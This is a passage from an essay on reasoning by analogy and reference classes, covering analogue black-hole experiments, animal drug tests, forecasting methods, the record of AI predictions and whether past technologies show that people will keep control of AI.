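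The physicist William Unruh found a way to study the problem in a fluid. According to *Hawking for everyone* (2024), he began in 1972 by imagining a fish that screams as it falls over a waterfall. Once the fish reaches the point where the water falls faster than sound can travel up through it, nobody above can hear its screams. In 1981 he showed that the equations for sound in such a flow have the same form as those for light around a black hole. If Hawking's reasoning is right, the flow should give off a faint hiss. Physicists call such a system a dumb hole, meaning a mute one.

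| Source: dumb hole | Target: black hole |
|---|---|
| Sound | Light |
| Flowing fluid | Space and time curved by gravity |
| Point where the fluid outruns sound | Horizon |
| The calculation involves waves shorter than the gaps between atoms, where the equations for fluids fail | The calculation involves waves so short that known theories probably fail |
| Radiates sound | Therefore, perhaps, radiates light |

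The fourth row is the reason for doing the experiment. Hawking's calculation may be wrong because it uses equations outside the range where they hold. The same calculation for a fluid certainly uses equations outside their range, since fluids consist of atoms. If the fluid still radiates, that fault need not make the prediction wrong.

In 2016 Jeff Steinhauer, of the Technion in Israel, reported that he had seen the effect. He used a Bose-Einstein condensate, a gas so cold that its atoms behave like a single quantum wave. Sound travels through it at less than a millimetre a second, so it is not hard to make the gas flow faster than sound. Steinhauer swept a step of laser light along a thin tube of rubidium atoms, so that the gas flowed slower than sound on one side of the step and faster on the other.

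He inferred the radiation from pictures of the gas, taken in about 4,600 repetitions of the experiment. Hawking's theory predicts that the sound comes in pairs, with one ripple on each side of the horizon, so he looked for ripples that matched across it. He found them, and their energies were distributed roughly as the theory predicts. He also reported that the more energetic pairs were entangled, meaning that the two ripples matched more closely than ordinary waves could, but that the less energetic pairs were not. Nobody could do this with a real black hole, because one member of each pair is inside it.

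Physicists still disagree about what Steinhauer saw. Earlier experiments with waves in water tanks had shown part of the effect, but the experimenters triggered it by sending in waves, whereas a black hole would have to radiate unprompted. In 2018, Ulf Leonhardt published a paper questioning Steinhauer's claim to have seen unprompted radiation. *Gravitational Waves and Black Hole perturbations in Acoustic Analogues* (2024) describes such radiation as still awaiting confirmation, and *Benasque Lectures on Gaussian Bosonic Systems and Analogue Gravity* (2025) lists how to observe the entanglement under realistic laboratory conditions as an open question. *The Infra-Red Road to Quantum Gravity* (2025) includes a more optimistic assessment that laboratory work has matured enough to confirm that the effect does not depend on the medium, though it leaves questions about the quantum theory of gravity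 open.

Even if Steinhauer was right about his gas, physicists disagree about what the result shows. He told the newspaper *Haaretz* that his work experimentally confirmed Hawking's prediction, while another physicist, Daniel Harlow, told *Quanta* that such experiments "won't teach us anything about black holes".

### The argument from the laboratory to the black hole

The philosophers Radin Dardashti, Karim Thébault and Eric Winsberg argued in 2017 that Steinhauer could be right. Crowther, Linnemann and Wüthrich (2019) set out this argument in *What we cannot learn from analogue experiments* in order to attack it. A simplified version follows.

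1. One model describes the laboratory system accurately enough for the purpose.
2. Another model, Hawking's, describes black holes accurately enough for the purpose.
3. The equations of the two models have the same form.
4. Nobody can observe whether black holes radiate.
5. Experimenters can observe that the laboratory system radiates.

From these they conclude that black holes radiate too.

Two unrelated systems may happen to obey equations of the same form, so besides the matching equations, Dardashti, Thébault and Winsberg needed a reason to think that it makes no difference what the systems are made of. Physicists call an effect universal if it appears in the same way in very different materials. In 2005 Unruh and Ralf Schützhold calculated that under certain conditions the physics of very short wavelengths hardly changes the radiation, whether the horizon is in a fluid or around a black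 hole. Experimenters could support this by finding the radiation in several different media, such as cold gases, water and light in glass. Thébault (2016), in *What Can We Learn From Analogue Experiments?*, concluded that a condensate can then "stand in" for a black hole.

He and his colleagues see this as close to ordinary experimental practice. In 2016 geophysicists wanted to know how well the iron in the earth's core conducts heat. They squeezed iron samples between diamonds and heated them with lasers until the pressure and temperature matched those in the cores of planets. They too studied one thing to learn about another, and they needed an argument that the samples were a fair substitute for the core.

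A laboratory system can closely resemble its target without being a substitute for it. An oil droplet bouncing on a vibrating bath of oil can move across the surface, steered by the waves it makes. Louis de Broglie proposed in the 1920s that a wave steers each quantum particle in much the same way. But nobody can observe de Broglie's wave, and other accounts of quantum mechanics do without it. In *What can bouncing oil droplets tell us about quantum mechanics?*, Evans and Thébault (2020) therefore classify the droplets as an illustration, which helps us understand how a guiding wave could produce the behavior of quantum particles but gives no evidence that such a wave exists.

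### Whether the argument assumes its conclusion

Crowther and colleagues object to the second step. Hawking's model implies that black holes radiate, so anyone who accepts that the model describes black holes accurately has already accepted the conclusion, and the experiments add nothing. They think the experiments can confirm that anything the model describes accurately will radiate, but not that real black holes are among those things.

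We have good reason to treat the accuracy of Hawking's model of black holes as an open question. The model belongs to a theory of how quantum matter behaves in curved space and time, and that theory has had few tests. According to Crowther and colleagues, the main one concerns the pattern of slightly denser and thinner regions in the early universe. Astronomers have measured the pattern the theory predicts, but the prediction also depends on a brief burst of very rapid expansion, and at least one rival account predicts the same pattern without using the theory.

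The calculation by Unruh and Schützhold does not settle the matter either. One of its conditions is that a preferred state of motion exists at very short wavelengths, which Einstein's relativity rules out. Experimenters have looked for signs of such a state, and Crowther and colleagues judge from the results that it probably does not exist.

An experiment on a stand-in can be informative even when the target is out of reach. No one has been to the earth's core, but geologists can tell from the speed of earthquake waves passing through it that it consists mostly of iron. This gives them evidence from the core itself that an iron sample is the right kind of stand-in. Physicists have plenty of evidence about black holes, including pictures of the glowing gas around two of them, but hardly any that bears on whether this part of Hawking's model is right.

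On this view, an experiment of the same kind could be more informative about a different target. *Cosmological production of dark matter in the Universe and in the laboratory* (2026) discusses condensates that imitate an expanding universe. It argues that physicists can extend results from these condensates to the real universe because they have already tested the underlying theory well in the real universe. Crowther and colleagues would dispute that, given their doubts about the evidence from the early universe, but both sides look for independent evidence that the theory applies to the target.

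Bayesians can reply to the charge of begging the question that they only have to assume Hawking's model has a probability above zero, not that it is right. *On the Limits of Experimental Knowledge* (2019) argues that if even this is circular, all learning from experience is circular, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. That seems correct. Crowther and colleagues make a better objection, that a laboratory result may have no bearing on the model's probability, whatever that probability is.

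### How far laboratory results could raise the probability

In *Hawking Radiation and Analogue Experiments*, Dardashti, Hartmann and colleagues (2019) use a Bayesian model to work out when such a result would bear on black holes. Let X be the claim that the physics of very short wavelengths makes no significant difference to the radiation in any of these systems, and let M be the claim that Hawking's model fits black holes. A successful experiment makes X more probable, because radiation in the laboratory is more likely if X is true. If M is also more likely when X is true, the experiment makes M more probable too. The formula for the linking premise gives the new probability of M, with X as the link and M as the conclusion.

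The result depends heavily on P(M | X), the probability that Hawking's model fits black holes if short wavelengths are not a problem. The table compares two people who both start with a probability of 0.6 for X and agree that each successful experiment is 1.9 times as likely if X is true as if it is false. The believer puts P(M | X) at 0.9, while the doubter, who thinks Hawking's model has other faults, puts it at 0.2. Both put P(M | not X) at 0.1.

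| Different kinds of system that radiate | Believer's probability for M | Doubter's probability for M |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.58 | 0.16 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Neither of them can get past their own figure for P(M | X), however many experiments succeed. In general the most that M can gain is

(1 − P(X)) × (P(M | X) − P(M | not X)),

which is 0.32 for the believer and 0.04 for the doubter. Dardashti and colleagues found that for someone who starts above 0.5 on X, three or four kinds of system can be enough to get close to this limit. They concluded that even an extraordinarily wide range of experiments would not establish Hawking radiation conclusively. Thébault had been more hopeful in an early version of his paper, where he thought that such experiments might give support that was "conclusive, rather than merely incremental".

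Crowther and colleagues doubt that M depends on X. They find it suspicious that physicists could become ever surer about black holes "without ever looking at a black hole", and they compare this to a case in the philosophy of mind. Functionalists think that anything organised in the right way is conscious, even the whole population of China if its people passed signals to one another as brain cells do. A dualist, who thinks that consciousness is something beyond physical organisation, gives this idea a probability of only 0.01. Suppose the dualist then observes thousands of conscious human beings, and each observation slightly raises the probability of the functionalist's general claim. The dualist will gradually have to admit that the population of China may be conscious, but can reasonably object that observing more human beings cannot settle that question.

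The parallel is a good warning against counting cases, but it weakens the argument from dumb holes less than it seems to. The dualist always expected human beings to be conscious, so observing them doesn't count against anything the dualist believed. But a physicist who thinks that the problem with short wavelengths ruins Hawking's calculation has some reason to expect no radiation from a fluid either, and would have to reconsider if it appeared. The physicist would then seem to have learned something about black holes. How much depends on the other reasons for doubting Hawking's model, which no experiment on a fluid can remove.

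Dardashti and colleagues also derived advice for experimenters. Other things being equal, physicists learn more about black holes from a medium whose physics they are less sure of, such as superfluid helium-3, than from a well-understood one such as a condensate. The reasoning is sound when other things are equal, because a result that everyone expected cannot change anyone's mind much. Nappo and Cangiotti (2022), in *What is so special about analogue simulations?*, reject the advice, pointing out that experimenters who do not understand a medium may be unable to tell whether they are seeing the counterpart of Hawking radiation or something else. Other things are then not equal, because the observation is less reliable evidence. The best medium would be one that physicists understand well enough to interpret the result, but not so well that they could confidently predict it.

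### A comparison with Galileo's moon

Nappo and Cangiotti think both sides exaggerate. They agree with the critics that Unruh and Schützhold's result holds only under certain conditions, and that nobody knows whether black holes meet them. Unruh and Schützhold themselves mentioned exceptions that do not look artificial. A rational person might therefore give X a starting probability well below 0.5. Someone who starts at 0.1 and otherwise agrees with the believer gains only 0.06 from the first successful experiment, compared with the believer's 0.11.

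But Nappo and Cangiotti reject the claim that the experiments confirm nothing. They answer the charge of circularity with Galileo's argument for mountains on the moon. Galileo had no independent proof that light behaves the same way near the moon as on earth, so an opponent could have accused him of begging the question, but his observations still supported his conclusion. They say that arguments from dumb holes likewise need only meet conditions like Hesse's. Hawking's model has to be a serious candidate for the truth about black holes, but the argument does not have to assume that it is true.

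Nappo and Cangiotti rely partly on Unruh for the claim that there is no critical difference. He granted that something might make black holes behave unlike every laboratory system, but found it "hard to imagine what that something could be". This is weak support, since nineteenth-century physicists found it just as hard to imagine light without a medium. Nappo and Cangiotti also cite a calculation in which Unruh treated a horizon as a kind of amplifier. The quantum noise that such an amplifier produces depends only on how it handles ordinary signals, so an experiment with ordinary waves in a tank can also show what quantum radiation to expect from the same horizon. This helps to connect the water tanks with Steinhauer's gas, but Nappo and Cangiotti acknowledge that an unknown theory of gravity could still change the result for black holes.

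Nappo and Cangiotti's comparison with Galileo is also not close enough for their argument. Galileo was explaining something he had seen on the moon, but nobody has seen anything near a black hole that Hawking radiation would explain. They concede that Galileo reasoned from an effect to its cause, whereas physicists experimenting on a dumb hole reason from similar causes to a similar effect. They say a better comparison is with medical researchers who give a drug to mice and predict what it will do to people.

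### Why an animal test seems to need its own answer

Medical researchers have a great advantage over physicists because they can usually give a drug to people after testing it on mice, as they did with meperidine. But they test it on mice to learn something before anyone takes it, and at that stage their problem is much like the one physicists have with black holes.

In the 1990s, the philosophers Hugh LaFollette and Niall Shanks argued that a mouse is a good guide to how a drug will affect people only if the drug works through the same causes in both. Researchers cannot assume that it does, because different species have often evolved different ways of doing the same job. To find out whether the causes are the same, it seems that researchers would already have to know how the drug works in people, in which case they would not need the mouse. The philosopher Daniel Steel named this problem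 the extrapolator's circle in his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*.

Steel's answer is that researchers can compare mice and people without knowing everything about people. He called his method comparative process tracing.

1. Find out in the animal by what chain of steps the substance produces its effect.
2. Use general knowledge of the two species to pick out the steps at which they are most likely to differ.
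3. Compare the species at those steps. If any difference early in the chain would show up at a later step, it is enough to check the later one.

One of his examples is aflatoxin, a poison from a mould that grows on peanuts and maize. It readily causes liver cancer in rats but hardly ever in mice, so the two animals support opposite conclusions about people. Some liver enzymes turn aflatoxin into a form that attaches to DNA and damages it, while others make that form harmless. Mice are much better than rats at making it harmless. Instead of feeding aflatoxin to people, researchers could therefore expose human liver cells to it in a dish and measure how much attached to the DNA. The human cells were more like those of rats, so rats were the better guide.

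This avoids the circularity because the researchers knew one step of the process in people and used the rats to infer the rest. Physicists cannot do the same with a black hole because they have no piece of one to study in the laboratory, whereas the researchers had human liver cells.

Steel's method depends on picking the right steps to compare. In 2006 doctors in London gave an antibody called TGN1412 to six healthy men, at one five-hundredth of a dose that monkeys had tolerated. All six became dangerously ill within hours, though they survived. The antibody acts on a protein found on immune cells, and its developers had checked that the monkeys' version of the protein matched the human one. That was a sensible comparison, but they missed a critical difference, which researchers found later. One type of immune cell carries the protein in people but not in those monkeys.

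### How often animal results hold for people

Because people eventually take many of these drugs, researchers can check how often animal tests have been right. In 2024 Benjamin Ineichen and colleagues published a review of reviews on this in *PLOS Biology*. They gathered 122 articles on treatments followed from animals to people, covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. They counted how many treatments reached each stage, and separately compared the results in animals and people.

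| Stage reached after animal studies | Share of treatments | Median time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Any study in people | 50% | 5 years |
| A randomised controlled trial | 40% | 7 years |
| Approval by a regulator | 5% | 10 years |

The review cited in the last row also found that positive results in animals and in people agreed in 86 per cent of cases, so that row does not mean that animal tests are wrong 95 per cent of the time.

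The two figures measure different things. To win approval, a treatment must work in people as it did in animals, but it also needs acceptable side effects, large trials and a company willing to pay for them, and it may have to compete with a drug that doctors already use. Half the treatments never reached a study in people, so nobody knows whether the animal results would have held. Others may still have been in development when the reviewers looked. The approval rate could therefore be low even if animal results are usually right about whether a treatment has some effect.

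The figure of 86 per cent may overstate how well animal studies predict results in people. Researchers choose the most promising treatments for trials, and journals are more likely to publish trials that succeed. Suppose that 80 per cent of published early trials report a benefit, whatever happened in the animals. A positive result in animals would then match the result in people 80 per cent of the time, even if animal studies had no predictive value. Only 5 per cent of the treatments won approval, although 40 per cent reached a randomised trial, so some early trials in people may have been as misleading as the animal studies they agreed with. Ineichen and colleagues suspected weaknesses in the design of both the animal studies and the early trials.

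Even with these faults, the review gives researchers a rough idea of how far to trust the step from animals to people before they know how a particular drug works. Nobody has a similar record for dumb holes. But the review covers only treatments that someone thought promising and safe enough to try on patients. Researchers who suspect that a chemical causes cancer are not allowed to test it in a trial on people, so they cannot assume that the same 86 per cent applies. They have to rely on evidence from people exposed by accident or at work, and on comparisons of single steps like the one with the liver cells.

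## How accurate have forecasts from similar past cases been?

Forecasters who reason from earlier cases can test their conclusions by waiting to see what happens. The United States Environmental Protection Agency relied on a comparison with the British oil port of Milford Haven when it approved an oil refinery at Eastport, Maine. Two researchers objected in 1986 that Milford Haven had not been operating long enough to show that it was safe. In February 1996, the supertanker *Sea Empress* ran aground near Milford Haven and spilled 70,000 tonnes of crude oil.

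Green and Armstrong (2004) tell this story in *Structured Analogies for Forecasting* to illustrate their suspicion that people often stop looking once they find one analogy that supports their forecast. A single bad forecast does not show how often such forecasts go wrong, so Green and Armstrong ran an experiment to find out, and published the final version in 2007.

### Strikes, takeovers and a threatened dam

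Green and Armstrong wrote short descriptions of eight real conflicts, disguising any that experts might have recognised, and listed three to six possible outcomes for each. In one, a country threatens to bomb its upstream neighbour's new dam, and the forecaster has to predict whether the neighbour will release more water and, if not, what the threatening government will do. They emailed the descriptions to people likely to know about conflicts or forecasting. Some of these experts simply chose the outcome they expected, which is called unaided judgement. The others followed a procedure Green and Armstrong called structured analogies.

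1. The expert describes as many similar conflicts as possible.
2. The expert lists how each one resembles the new conflict and differs from it, and rates the similarity from 0 to 10.
3. The expert matches the outcome of each earlier conflict to one of the possible outcomes of the new one.
4. The researchers take the outcome of the conflict with the highest rating as the forecast.

One expert, for example, compared a hostile bid for a telephone company to a bank takeover (rated 8), a merger of government agencies (4) and a merger of two facilities (3). The bank takeover had gone through at about the price first offered, so the forecast was that the telephone company bid would too.

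Five people who knew what had happened rated the possible outcomes, and a forecast counted as correct if it matched the outcome they rated highest.

| Conflict | Correct by chance | Correct by unaided judgement | Correct by structured analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 0% | 8% |
| Artists' sit-in at a gallery | 17% | 10% | 27% |
| Pay claim by professional athletes | 25% | 18% | 57% |
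| Employee's grievance | 25% | 31% | 36% |
| Investment in new factories | 33% | 36% | 38% |
| Appliance sales in supermarkets | 33% | 38% | 50% |
| Threatened dam | 33% | 50% | 92% |
| Nurses' pay dispute | 33% | 73% | 57% |
| Average | 28% | 32% | 46% |

The averages come from 106 forecasts by unaided judgement and 97 by structured analogies. Experts who used unaided judgement did little better than chance, and structured analogies did better in seven of the eight conflicts. But most of the difference comes from the athletes and the dam. Without those two conflicts, the averages are 31 per cent for unaided judgement and 36 per cent for structured analogies. Green and Armstrong acknowledge that eight conflicts are a small sample.

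Experts who thought of only one similar conflict were right 38 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for those who thought of two or more. Experts who thought of at least two and had direct experience of the closest one did best, at 60 per cent, but that figure rests on only 23 forecasts, about three for each conflict. These experts may also have already known more about such conflicts, although long experience as a conflict specialist did not by itself improve accuracy.

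Experts who thought of several analogies made more accurate forecasts even though the forecast used only the closest one, perhaps because an expert who can think of three conflicts is more likely to find a very similar one. When the researchers instead counted every analogy as a vote, accuracy fell to 40 per cent. In the 22 cases where experts predicted something other than what their analogies implied, they were right 25 per cent of the time, whereas the rule would have been right 45 per cent of the time.

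Experts' confidence did not help identify the accurate forecasts either. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that, in a related study by the same two researchers, 68 high-confidence forecasts were 28 per cent accurate and 35 low-confidence forecasts were 41 per cent accurate.

Later tests also favour analogies, though by varying amounts. Nikolopoulos, Litsa and colleagues (2014), in *Relative performance of methods for forecasting Special Events*, asked experts to predict the results of two government schemes, one that subsidised students' laptops and one that taught parents about internet safety. Twenty experts used unaided judgement. Another twenty listed and rated analogies before making the final forecast themselves, and their forecasts were 8.4 per cent more accurate on average. Five experts who discussed their analogies over dinner improved on unaided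 judgement by 54.4 per cent, but this figure comes from a single group, which made one forecast for each question. The experts who used unaided judgement also gave ranges that they were 90 per cent sure would contain the answer, but only 38 per cent of the ranges did.

In *Relative performance of judgemental methods for forecasting the success of megaprojects*, Litsiou, Polychronakis and Karami tested 55 people with some relevant knowledge on a disguised space mission. Analogies again beat unaided judgement. They cite a calculation by the inventors of structured analogies that the method cuts errors by an average of 40 per cent, based on ten comparisons in three studies. Since the two later tests share an author, more tests by researchers with no connection to the method would be useful.

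### Counting how similar projects turned out

An expert who can recall three similar strikes has to base a forecast on the closest one. A motorway planner can make a better forecast because engineers have built hundreds of motorways and recorded their costs.

Green and Armstrong retell how the psychologist Daniel Kahneman once joined a small team designing a course on decision making for Israeli high schools. He asked each member how long it would take to prepare a proposal for the education ministry, and their answers ranged from 18 to 30 months. He then asked a member with long experience of such work how similar projects had gone. The man recalled that about 40 per cent of the teams had given up, and that none of the others had finished in less than seven years. He also thought that their own team was below average. He had known all this when he made his first estimate, but had not used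 it. The project took eight years.

People can make such an estimate by thinking through the steps of their own project, which Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the inside view, or by looking at what happened in similar projects, which they called the outside view. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes how planners first used reference class forecasting, a formal method based on the outside view, for a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Planners choose a reference class of comparable finished projects, work out how far each one exceeded its estimated cost, and raise their own estimate accordingly.

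For example, suppose four out of five earlier road schemes cost no more than 32 per cent above their estimates, a figure British planners have used. If engineers estimate that a new motorway will cost £100 million, and the government accepts a one-in-five risk of going over budget, it should set aside £132 million.

The planners need only assume, as with Laplace's rule, that whatever made earlier road estimates too low still affects new ones. They do not need to know what it is. The assumption is reasonable because many roads have been finished, their estimates can be compared with their final costs, and the same sorts of people made the estimates for the same sorts of reasons. It would become less reasonable if promoters learned that officials always add 32 per cent and lowered their estimates to compensate.

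Choosing a reference class still requires a judgement about similarity, and the accounts of finished projects do not show which class to use. Researchers have put the average cost overrun at 40 per cent for railways, 73 per cent for information technology, 96 per cent for dams and 157 per cent for Olympic Games. A new computer system for running trains is both a railway project and an information technology project. If its engineers estimate a cost of £100 million, the average overrun implies a final cost of £140 million using the railway figure and £173 million using the information technology figure.

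Evaluations of the method are mixed. Park (2021), in *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment*, compared Britain, which has required reference class forecasting since 2003, with the United States. Britain beat its target for the share of projects finished within budget by 12 per cent, while the United States fell short of its target by 17 per cent. The two countries differ in other ways, so the method may not explain the whole difference. Beating the target can also mean that costs were overestimated. If a government sets budgets that should hold 80 per cent of the time and they hold 90 per cent of the time, it has set aside more money than it meant to.

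*The processes of public megaproject cost estimation*, a case study of a large public project called the Signalling Programme, reaches the opposite conclusion, and its subtitle refers to "the inaccuracy of reference class forecasting". One project is weak evidence against the method, since a budget with a one-in-five risk of overrun should be exceeded one time in five. But a method that is accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular project, especially if few finished projects closely resemble it.

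### The railway and the space programme

Forecasters usually turn to analogy when there is no class of similar past cases to count. In the early 1960s, NASA had no earlier space programmes whose effects on society it could examine, so it sponsored a study that compared its own programme with the railway. The historian Bruce Mazlish edited the results, published in 1965 as *The Railroad and the Space Program*.

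*The Railroad and the Space Program Revisited* (Launius, 2014) discusses an earlier book whose contributors studied several episodes in American railway history. In each, they tried to infer what the space programme might do from the railway's impact in one area. Launius reads the book as an attempt to learn how a government can encourage private investment in infrastructure. He returned to the comparison because commercial space flight had raised that question again.

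Even the railway's effects were disputed. One of the contributors, the economist Robert Fogel, had argued in 1964 that the United States of 1890 would have been only slightly poorer without railways, because canals and wagons would have carried much of the freight. If he was right, anyone who expected the space programme to transform the economy as the railway had done was starting from a false premise.

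No one can score the book's analogy as Green and Armstrong scored theirs, because a statement about the "possible" effects of space flight gives no quantity or date. Readers could use the comparison to decide which effects to look for, such as new ways of managing large organisations, but not to estimate how likely those effects were.

### Technology forecasts that researchers have scored

In 2013 Shannon Fye and colleagues scored a large collection of other technology forecasts that were specific enough to check. Of the several features they tested, only the method and how far ahead the forecast looked made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, did better than qualitative ones, and forecasts for the near future did better than those for the distant future. Experts were good at predicting that something would happen but less good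 at predicting when.

In 2018, Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti assessed forecasts made in the 1990s about military technology in about 2020. They judged the forecasts surprisingly accurate overall, and more accurate for technologies that gather and process information than for those meant to have physical effects, such as weapons. This shows that forecasts more than twenty years ahead can be accurate. But armies also decide which technologies to fund, and when a forecast guides their spending, that spending may help produce the technology it predicted.

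Neither result measures how accurate analogy is, because a qualitative forecast may come from a comparison with an earlier technology, from knowledge of what laboratories are working on, or from a guess. We can blame an error on an analogy only if we know the forecaster relied on it.

### Forecasts about artificial intelligence

Most early forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI) leave out this information. Stuart Armstrong (not the Armstrong who worked with Green) and Sotala examined 95 predictions of when AI would match human abilities in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). Experts contradicted one another, and their dates looked much like those of non-experts and of earlier predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts both most often put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. This is good evidence that the experts had no special skill at predicting AI, but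 it doesn't give an accuracy rate, because many of the predicted dates were still in the future in 2012.

Muehlhauser (2016) went back to the original sources of many early predictions and found that a few forecasters had recorded their reasons. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good argued that a human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, but that only a million of those years were spent in human form. He concluded that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. After that, building a machine like a baby, and then one like the baby Newton, would mostly be a matter of money. Good guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

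Good assumed that what took evolution little time would take engineers little extra effort. The date he predicted was wrong, but nobody had built the artificial lizard by 1978 either. The missed date does not refute his analogy, because he may have been right that the step from lizard to baby is short and wrong about how long it would take to reach the lizard.

Some early AI researchers believed that all intelligent behaviour follows the same principles, and that whoever found them in chess could apply them elsewhere. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of the field, predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. The belief in shared principles got a fairer test in 1997, when a computer beat the champion Garry Kasparov, but the methods that won did not lead to general intelligence. Here the linking premise was at fault, because the program won by searching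 millions of positions a second, which is of little use for holding a conversation.

By then Stuart Russell (who had worked with Davies on determination rules) and Peter Norvig had made a much better forecast about chess. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020), Russell and Norvig plotted the ratings of the best chess programs since 1965, extended the line, and correctly predicted that a program would overtake Kasparov in 1997. This was an induction from measurements of a single ability, so they did not have to assume that chess resembles anything else. Gruetzemacher and colleagues consider this forecast an exception. They think most earlier AI forecasts did badly, perhaps because their targets were much vaguer than a chess rating.

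Collections of famous predictions can also make forecasters look worse than they were. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years, but Minsky denied having said it. Muehlhauser notes that in a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, only 27 per cent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years.

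More recent forecasters have erred in the other direction. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants how likely an AI system was to reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The AI experts gave this an average probability of 8.6 per cent, and superforecasters, people with an excellent record on other questions, gave it 2.3 per cent. Two companies announced such results in July 2025, and the institute found that year that both groups had also underestimated progress on other AI tests. The low estimate alone does not show how the superforecasters reached it, so it is only a guess that they relied too heavily on base rates.

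Hardly any forecasts of human-level AI can be scored yet. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. They also report that the median date in a large survey of AI researchers moved 13 years earlier when the survey was repeated a year later. The researchers may have had good reason to change their minds, but nobody can yet tell which survey was more accurate.

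### Taking a record into a new field

Green and Armstrong's figures give some guidance for forecasting a new pay dispute, and the record of earlier motorways gives a good deal of guidance for budgeting for a new one. Using either record in another field requires a further analogy, whose linking premise is that whatever made the method work in the first field is also present in the second.

Someone might use structured analogies to predict how governments will respond to a new technology, giving the experts about as many possible outcomes as in the eight conflicts. The method would be right 46 per cent of the time if it worked as well as it did there, and 28 per cent if it did no better than chance. Someone who thinks these two cases equally likely should expect it to be right 37 per cent of the time (0.5 × 0.46 + 0.5 × 0.28).

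A good forecasting record in one field may not carry over to another. The superforecasters earned theirs mostly on questions about politics and economics, looking months rather than years ahead, and the record was long enough to rule out luck. But they were not better than the AI experts at predicting a gold medal in mathematics.

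## Do past technologies support an induction about AI or only an analogy?

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) listed things that critics said no machine would ever do, such as use words properly, learn from experience, have a sense of humour or enjoy strawberries and cream. The critics usually gave no reasons, but Turing suspected that they were relying on "scientific induction". A person who has seen thousands of machines, each ugly and useless for anything but one narrow purpose, concludes that all machines must be like that.

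Turing objected that the sample of machines was too narrow. Most English children, he wrote, reason the same way when they decide that everybody speaks English and that it is silly to learn French. By the rule of succession, after a thousand limited machines, the next one is almost certain to be limited too. This estimate is about right if the next machine is another sewing machine, but it was a poor guide to the digital computer.

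Turing also suggested that the familiar machines were so limited because most of them could store very little. Until shortly before he wrote, even a store of a thousand digits was rare. A large store would therefore be a critical difference between a computer and those machines, since their limits depended on storage. This objection is better than a general complaint that the sample is too narrow, because Turing identified the property missing from it.

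Alan Turing admitted that he had no very convincing arguments for his view that machines could think, and he offered mostly comparisons instead. In a small atomic pile (an early nuclear reactor), a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, while in a large enough pile the disturbance keeps growing. Turing thought that most human minds respond to a new idea like the small pile, but that a few produce a whole theory from it. He then asked whether a machine could do the same. He used the analogy to find a question to investigate and didn't claim that it gave the answer.

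### The argument from past technologies

Arguments of this kind now more often concern what AI will do to society. A common one, simplified, goes like this.

1. Past technologies, such as the steam engine, the car and the internet, changed society without taking control of it away from people.
2. AI is a technology.
3. Therefore AI will probably change society without taking control of it away from people.

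This argument looks like the induction about metals, and both its premises seem true. But metals conduct electricity because of the structure that makes them metals. It is much less clear that people kept control of past technologies because of what makes them technologies, since the word covers almost anything people make for a purpose. A car stays under control partly because it has no plans and needs fuel and a driver to move.

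So the argument also needs the premise that whatever kept past technologies under control will work on AI. A defender might say that AI runs in buildings that need electricity, that customers can stop paying for it, and that governments can regulate it. An opponent might answer that AI systems can write programs and carry out plans, which no steam engine could do. Both are arguing by analogy, because they are comparing features of AI with those of earlier technologies.

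Adding more technologies to the list does little to settle this, just as testing more mice did little for the drug. Suppose a historian lists fifty technologies, all of which people kept under control. The rule of succession gives a probability of 51/52, or 0.98, that people will control the next technology of the same kind. If someone thinks AI is 60 per cent likely to be of the same kind in this respect, and gives even odds of control if it is not, they should put the probability that people keep control of AI at 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.79. Fifty more such technologies would raise this by less than 0.01.

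The list of past technologies is also selective. However dangerous technologies are, people looking back will find none that killed everyone, because nobody would have survived to record it. By contrast, a metal that failed to conduct would have shown up in the tests. Philosophers disagree about how much this selection effect weakens the record as evidence.

The same history can support an induction about how fast AI will be adopted. New technologies take years to spread, partly because buyers have to find the money, train their staff and replace old equipment. A hospital that buys an AI system has to do all of this too, so it is reasonable to count AI as one more case when forecasting how fast hospitals will adopt it.

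People sometimes infer the bolder conclusion from the modest one. *AI is not normal technology*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accuses the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of doing this. According to the essay, they argue that AI's effects will arrive gradually, that AI is therefore continuous with past technologies, and that it is therefore a normal technology. The essay objects that a change can be slow and still be unlike any earlier one. That objection is correct, even if the essay misrepresents Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

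### The reference class problem

A forecaster who wants a base rate for AI has to choose a class of past cases. Technologies are one option, but AI, like any case, belongs to many classes, and the outcome occurred at different rates in them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Planners of a train-control system face it when they decide whether to classify the project as a railway or a computer system, though the average overruns for those two classes are only 33 percentage points apart. The classes that people propose for AI differ much more.

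| Class | Number of past cases | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|
| Inventions | Many thousands | Most of them changed very little |
| General-purpose technologies, which a whole economy comes to use, such as the steam engine | Perhaps two dozen | They spread over decades and made people richer |
| Weapons | Hundreds | States that got them first often gained power over others |
| The appearance of a more capable species | One that we know well, our own | Other apes came to depend on what people decided |

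People agree that AI is an invention and that armies use it, but they disagree about which of these facts matters most for the outcome in question. The class of inventions has the most cases, but it includes things as unlike AI as the zip fastener. The appearance of our species is closest to what worries people about very capable AI, but it is a single case, and unlike AI, the first humans were not designed or sold.

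### Semi-informative priors

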